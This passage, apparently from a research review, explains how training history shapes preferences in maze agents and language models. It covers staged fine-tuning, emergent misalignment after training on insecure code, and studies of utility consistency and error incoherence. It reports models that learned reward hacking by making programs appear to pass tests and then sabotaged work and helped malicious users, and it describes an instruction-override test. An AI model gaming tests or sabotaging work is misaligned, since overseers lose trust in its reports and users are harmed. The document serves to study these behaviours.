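Each test maze contained two objects. One new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which form 276 possible pairs. Each agent did 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either.

None of these 108 agents had ever had to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, as chess organisations do for players, and predicted choices from the difference:

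P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 200 points means that the agent should choose A 76% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores identified the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would get 50%. (This figure covers 298 agents, because Brown and Young later trained another 190 in mazes with a second, unrewarded object.)

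The scores also indicated that agents had usually come to value a goal's shape more than its colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' agents also tended to follow colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time after training on a yellow line. Which feature an agent comes to value seems to depend on the particular shapes and colours, and on how its network processes images.

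Agents kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, as well as a new one for crosses. On average, agents whose training goals had included more distinct features pursued more kinds of object.

If the two goals shared a feature, training on the second made the agent value that feature more but limited how much it came to value the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is the same blocking effect as in the experiments with lights and tones, and here it affects which objects an agent pursues. Reversing the order of the two goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably, though order made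 little difference when the goals had no feature in common.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ is a list with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. S is a table that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects others. When an agent can reach objects a and b, the model predicts that it will reach a first with probability

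P(a) = e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b))

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither. In training with only a goal object, the corresponding probability is p = e^v / (1 + e^v). The model simulates each stage by adjusting w in small steps to increase

J = p + τ[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second, weighted by τ, rewards randomness, which stops the goal's value from growing for ever. Working out the slope of J gives the direction and relative size of each step:

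change in w ∝ (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

The change is zero when v = 1/τ, so each stage ends when the goal's value has reached that level. Brown and Young's fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a final value of 1.43 and a predicted success rate of 81%. If w₀ is the list at the start of a stage and v₀ is the goal's value then, the list at the end is approximately

w = w₀ + (1/τ − v₀) Sᵀφ / |Sᵀφ|²

As in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, all the features share one shortfall.

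The arithmetic is easier if training on one feature has no effect on the others. Each stage then raises the goal's value to 1/τ and divides the increase between the goal's colour and shape in proportion to their strengths. Suppose 1/τ is 1.2, all values start at zero, and the strengths are 4 for red, 4 for diamond and 8 for cross. The first stage on a red diamond gives 0.6 to red and 0.6 to diamond. When the goal changes to a red cross, red already supplies 0.6 of the 1.2. The remaining 0.6 goes one third to red and two thirds to cross, which gives the third row of the table:

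| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Red diamond only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The last two agents trained on the same goals but chose differently between a black diamond and a blue cross. The agent that started with the diamond went to the diamond 42% of the time and the cross 35% of the time. The other went to the cross 47% of the time and the diamond 32%.

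In this example, the diamond keeps its value through the second stage because the mazes no longer contain any diamonds, so no update lowers it. But if the goal is a red cross and the maze also contains an unrewarded red diamond, the update lowers the diamond's value. It also raises the value of red because the goal is red, and lowers it because the diamond is red too. These two effects on red nearly cancel once the agent reaches one of the two objects in nearly every episode, so most of the credit goes to the cross. The misplaced coins in CoinRun probably helped for a similar reason, by separating the coin from the end of the level.

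The full model has 57 settings, the same for all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with versions that ignored part of the training history. The table gives the average KL divergence between the predicted and actual choices, so lower numbers are better:

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Treats all stages as simultaneous | 0.153 | 0.202 |
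| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Predicts equal chances | 0.368 | 0.378 |

A model that adds up separate values for an object's features can do no better than 0.125 on all the agents, and it would reach that only if each agent's values were fitted directly to its choices. So the full model closes about 89% of the gap between assuming equal chances and the best result such a model could get. It also predicted two-stage agents fairly well, though none were used to fit it, which is good evidence that it captures something real about how the preferences form.

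The comparison supports a strong role for training history and a weaker one for the order of the stages. Ignoring the first stage made the predictions much worse, but treating both stages as simultaneous hardly hurt the overall fit. The order effects in the experiments are real, but Brown and Young conclude that they explain a fairly small part of the variation and that the model may not capture them fully.

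All the agents used the same kind of network, the same training algorithm and the same kind of maze. Each training history had only two stages and one random starting point. Treating an agent's liking for a red cross as its liking for red plus its liking for crosses suits these objects, but it might fail for a goal like "a meal with friends", where the parts matter in combination. The scores measure only which object an agent reaches, so a simple rule of steering towards anything cross-shaped would produce them as well as a plan would.

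### Language models trained in stages

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text. They then usually train it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and after that to favour some answers over others (preference optimisation). In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through the last two stages. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics and used another model, GPT-4o, to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

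Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. When one model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was near its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model was instead trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points. These shifts matched the training data, in which Bhatia and colleagues classified 72% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive, although neither collection was compiled to teach opinions.

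Preference optimisation with two popular datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems to understate them slightly, since support on climate change rose by up to 27 points. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style. When the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers with opposite opinions, direct preference optimisation (DPO) increased support on immigration by 53 points. Another method, PPO, still changed almost nothing, because it penalised the model for moving away from its fine-tuned behaviour. An old preference can therefore survive because the new data don't contradict it, as in Brown and Young's mazes, or because the training method keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

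Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the data and the method separately. They used survey questions that different groups of Americans tend to answer differently. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned 11 copies of a model on mixtures ranging from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers, then trained each copy again on various mixtures.

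A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the leaning from every copy. DPO on a balanced mixture barely changed the copies' leanings, and neutralising a strong leaning with DPO required a clear majority of opposing answers. For some sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to each question, no mixture neutralised certain leanings. One reason may be that a model with a strong leaning gives the same answer every time, so all its answers get the same reward and it learns nothing from comparing them. Kobayashi and colleagues' agents similarly learned nothing from batches in which every attempt failed.

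Models with the same final leaning could differ in how easily it changed. Liu and colleagues took models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training and told them to disregard earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. The instruction flipped 39% of the Democratic answers in models that the first stage had left neutral, 14% in models it had made lean Democratic, and 2% in models it had made lean Republican.

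Scaling back the changes that the last stage had made to the model's weights produced nearly the opposite result. It flipped 59% of the answers in models whose first stage had leaned Republican, but only 1% in those whose first stage had leaned Democratic. This result is less surprising, because partly undoing a reversal should bring back some of the earlier preference. Still, the two tests show that a model's current answers are a poor guide to how it will respond to further pressure or training.

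The leanings also passed to other models. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the answers that two models with opposite biases gave to maths problems and other questions that didn't explicitly ask for opinions. The smaller models then differed in the same direction on the opinion questions. This study and *Value Drifts* measure only models' answers, so neither shows that a model will act on its opinions.

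### A changed goal, persona, skill or prompt

Training on a narrow task can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then behaved in toxic and problematic ways on general prompts, especially GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the insecure code when it was requested for educational purposes.

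Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for example by making a program appear to pass its tests. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users in other situations. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

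At least four kinds of change could explain such results, and each should respond differently to testing:

- **Skill.** The model may have become worse at writing secure code. If so, it should also have trouble finding the holes when someone asks for them.
- **Prompt.** The model may have learned to misbehave only when a request resembles its training examples. Changing the format or wording should then remove the effect.
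- **Persona.** The model may have started to imitate a different sort of character, such as a careless or malicious assistant. Its tone, opinions and advice should change together, even on topics with nothing in common.
- **Goal.** The model may have begun to work towards an outcome. It should then pass versions of the route test and the devaluation test.

The comparisons suggest that the misbehaviour isn't simply a loss of skill, since the educational examples contained the same faulty code. They also suggest that the model learns from what a request implies about the sort of assistant that would answer it. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reviews further evidence for a change of persona. Researchers have found features inside models that correspond to personas and help cause the broad misbehaviour. One study found that adopting a generally bad character is an easier solution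 for a model than learning to misbehave in only one area. Harmless training data can also change a model's persona. After Betley and colleagues trained models to use outdated names for birds, the models began to answer as if it were the 19th century.

A persona can include goals, so explaining a model's behaviour by its persona doesn't rule out explaining it by a goal. Someone playing a saboteur, for example, may plan carefully. But a hostile answer to a question is poor evidence of a goal, because the model has no obstacle to overcome and no outcome to check. Sabotage in a task with several steps is better evidence, particularly if the model changes its method when the first attempt fails.

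It is also unclear how far these results apply to ordinary training. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Minder and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on one narrow kind of data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and recommend mixing in harmless data. This is a good objection to treating the insecure-code experiments as forecasts. It applies less to MacDiarmid and colleagues' work, which used programming tasks from Anthropic's own training.

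### Whether preferences become more consistent

Ruthenis expected an agent's separate goals to merge as it thought about them. If that happens in language models, the more capable ones might have more consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked a model which of two described states of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer, then repeated the questions with the descriptions in reverse order.

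The researchers then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which represents how much the utility varies from one answer to the next. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where Φ converts its input into a probability with the normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The better such numbers predict a model's choices, the more consistent its preferences are.

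This fit improved as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cyclical preferences, the kind that a money pump exploits. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. A money pump would therefore rarely work on the largest models, at least if they acted on these answers.

Other tests came closer to goal-directed behaviour. One used situations that could lead to a good or a bad outcome. If the good outcome is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a model that values situations for their consequences should give a utility of about 7 to a situation with a 70% chance of the good outcome, and about 2 to one with a 20% chance. More capable models fitted this pattern better, but the fit was poor when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. In another test, models answered open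 questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The forced choice is a weakness of the method, because a model with no preference must still pick an option, and small differences in wording might decide which. Swapping the order of the options helps, because a model that always answers "A" is then scored as indifferent. But consistent answers may reflect what the model has learned about human opinions. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities were more similar to one another, and suggest that overlapping training text is the cause. They think the utilities are too well structured to merely reflect bias in the data. That may be right, but a model could learn a well-structured ranking from text and use it only to answer questions about preferences.

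Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency in a different way, by giving models the same task at least 30 times and examining their mistakes. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if its average result is almost right but individual attempts go wrong in different ways.

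A coding task with ten tests shows how this works. For each test, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the correct result is 1. If a model passes a test with probability p, the error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p):

| Model | Average error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same five tests and fails the other five | 0.5 | 0 |
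| Passes each test half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Passes each test 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first two models have the same error, but only the second is unpredictable. The third is much more reliable than either, but it has the highest incoherence because its few mistakes are scattered. A high incoherence score therefore doesn't mean that a model usually behaves erratically.

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, in science questions, coding and safety tests. Attempts tend to be longer on harder tasks, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer ones were clearly more incoherent, although both groups did about equally well. The effect is therefore unlikely to come only from harder questions or from the link between accuracy and incoherence in the table.

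Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, the larger ones' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks did better overall, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably over many steps. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, which helps with exam questions but not with irreversible actions.

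Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They qualify this conclusion because their tasks had correct answers and, they believe, training had no serious fault in what it rewarded. If training rewards the wrong thing, that fault may cause most of a more capable model's errors. The frontier models they tested date from 2025, and the experiments don't identify what causes the variance in the models' errors.

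These findings are compatible with *Utility Engineering*, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make different mistakes each time it tries to bring one about. A chess player who wants to win every game may still lose each one in a different way. In Hägele and colleagues' tests, a model that pursued the same wrong goal by different methods might get a high incoherence score if those methods failed different tests.

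Consistent choices don't show that an agent plans towards a single goal. Ranking options with a table of 500 numbers would produce no cycles of preference, but the table couldn't plan. In a more realistic example, Brown and Young's maze agents, a single scale describes each agent's choices well, but the values on that scale come from separate preferences for colours and shapes, some of which formed in different stages of training. This fits Turner's view that an agent can trade off different things without having a single goal.

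Mazeika and colleagues compared different models, so their results can't show whether separate goals merge within one model as it learns. To find out, researchers would have to follow a single agent through training and check at each stage whether it had started to accept substitutes in the way Ruthenis predicts, even though it was not rewarded for doing so.
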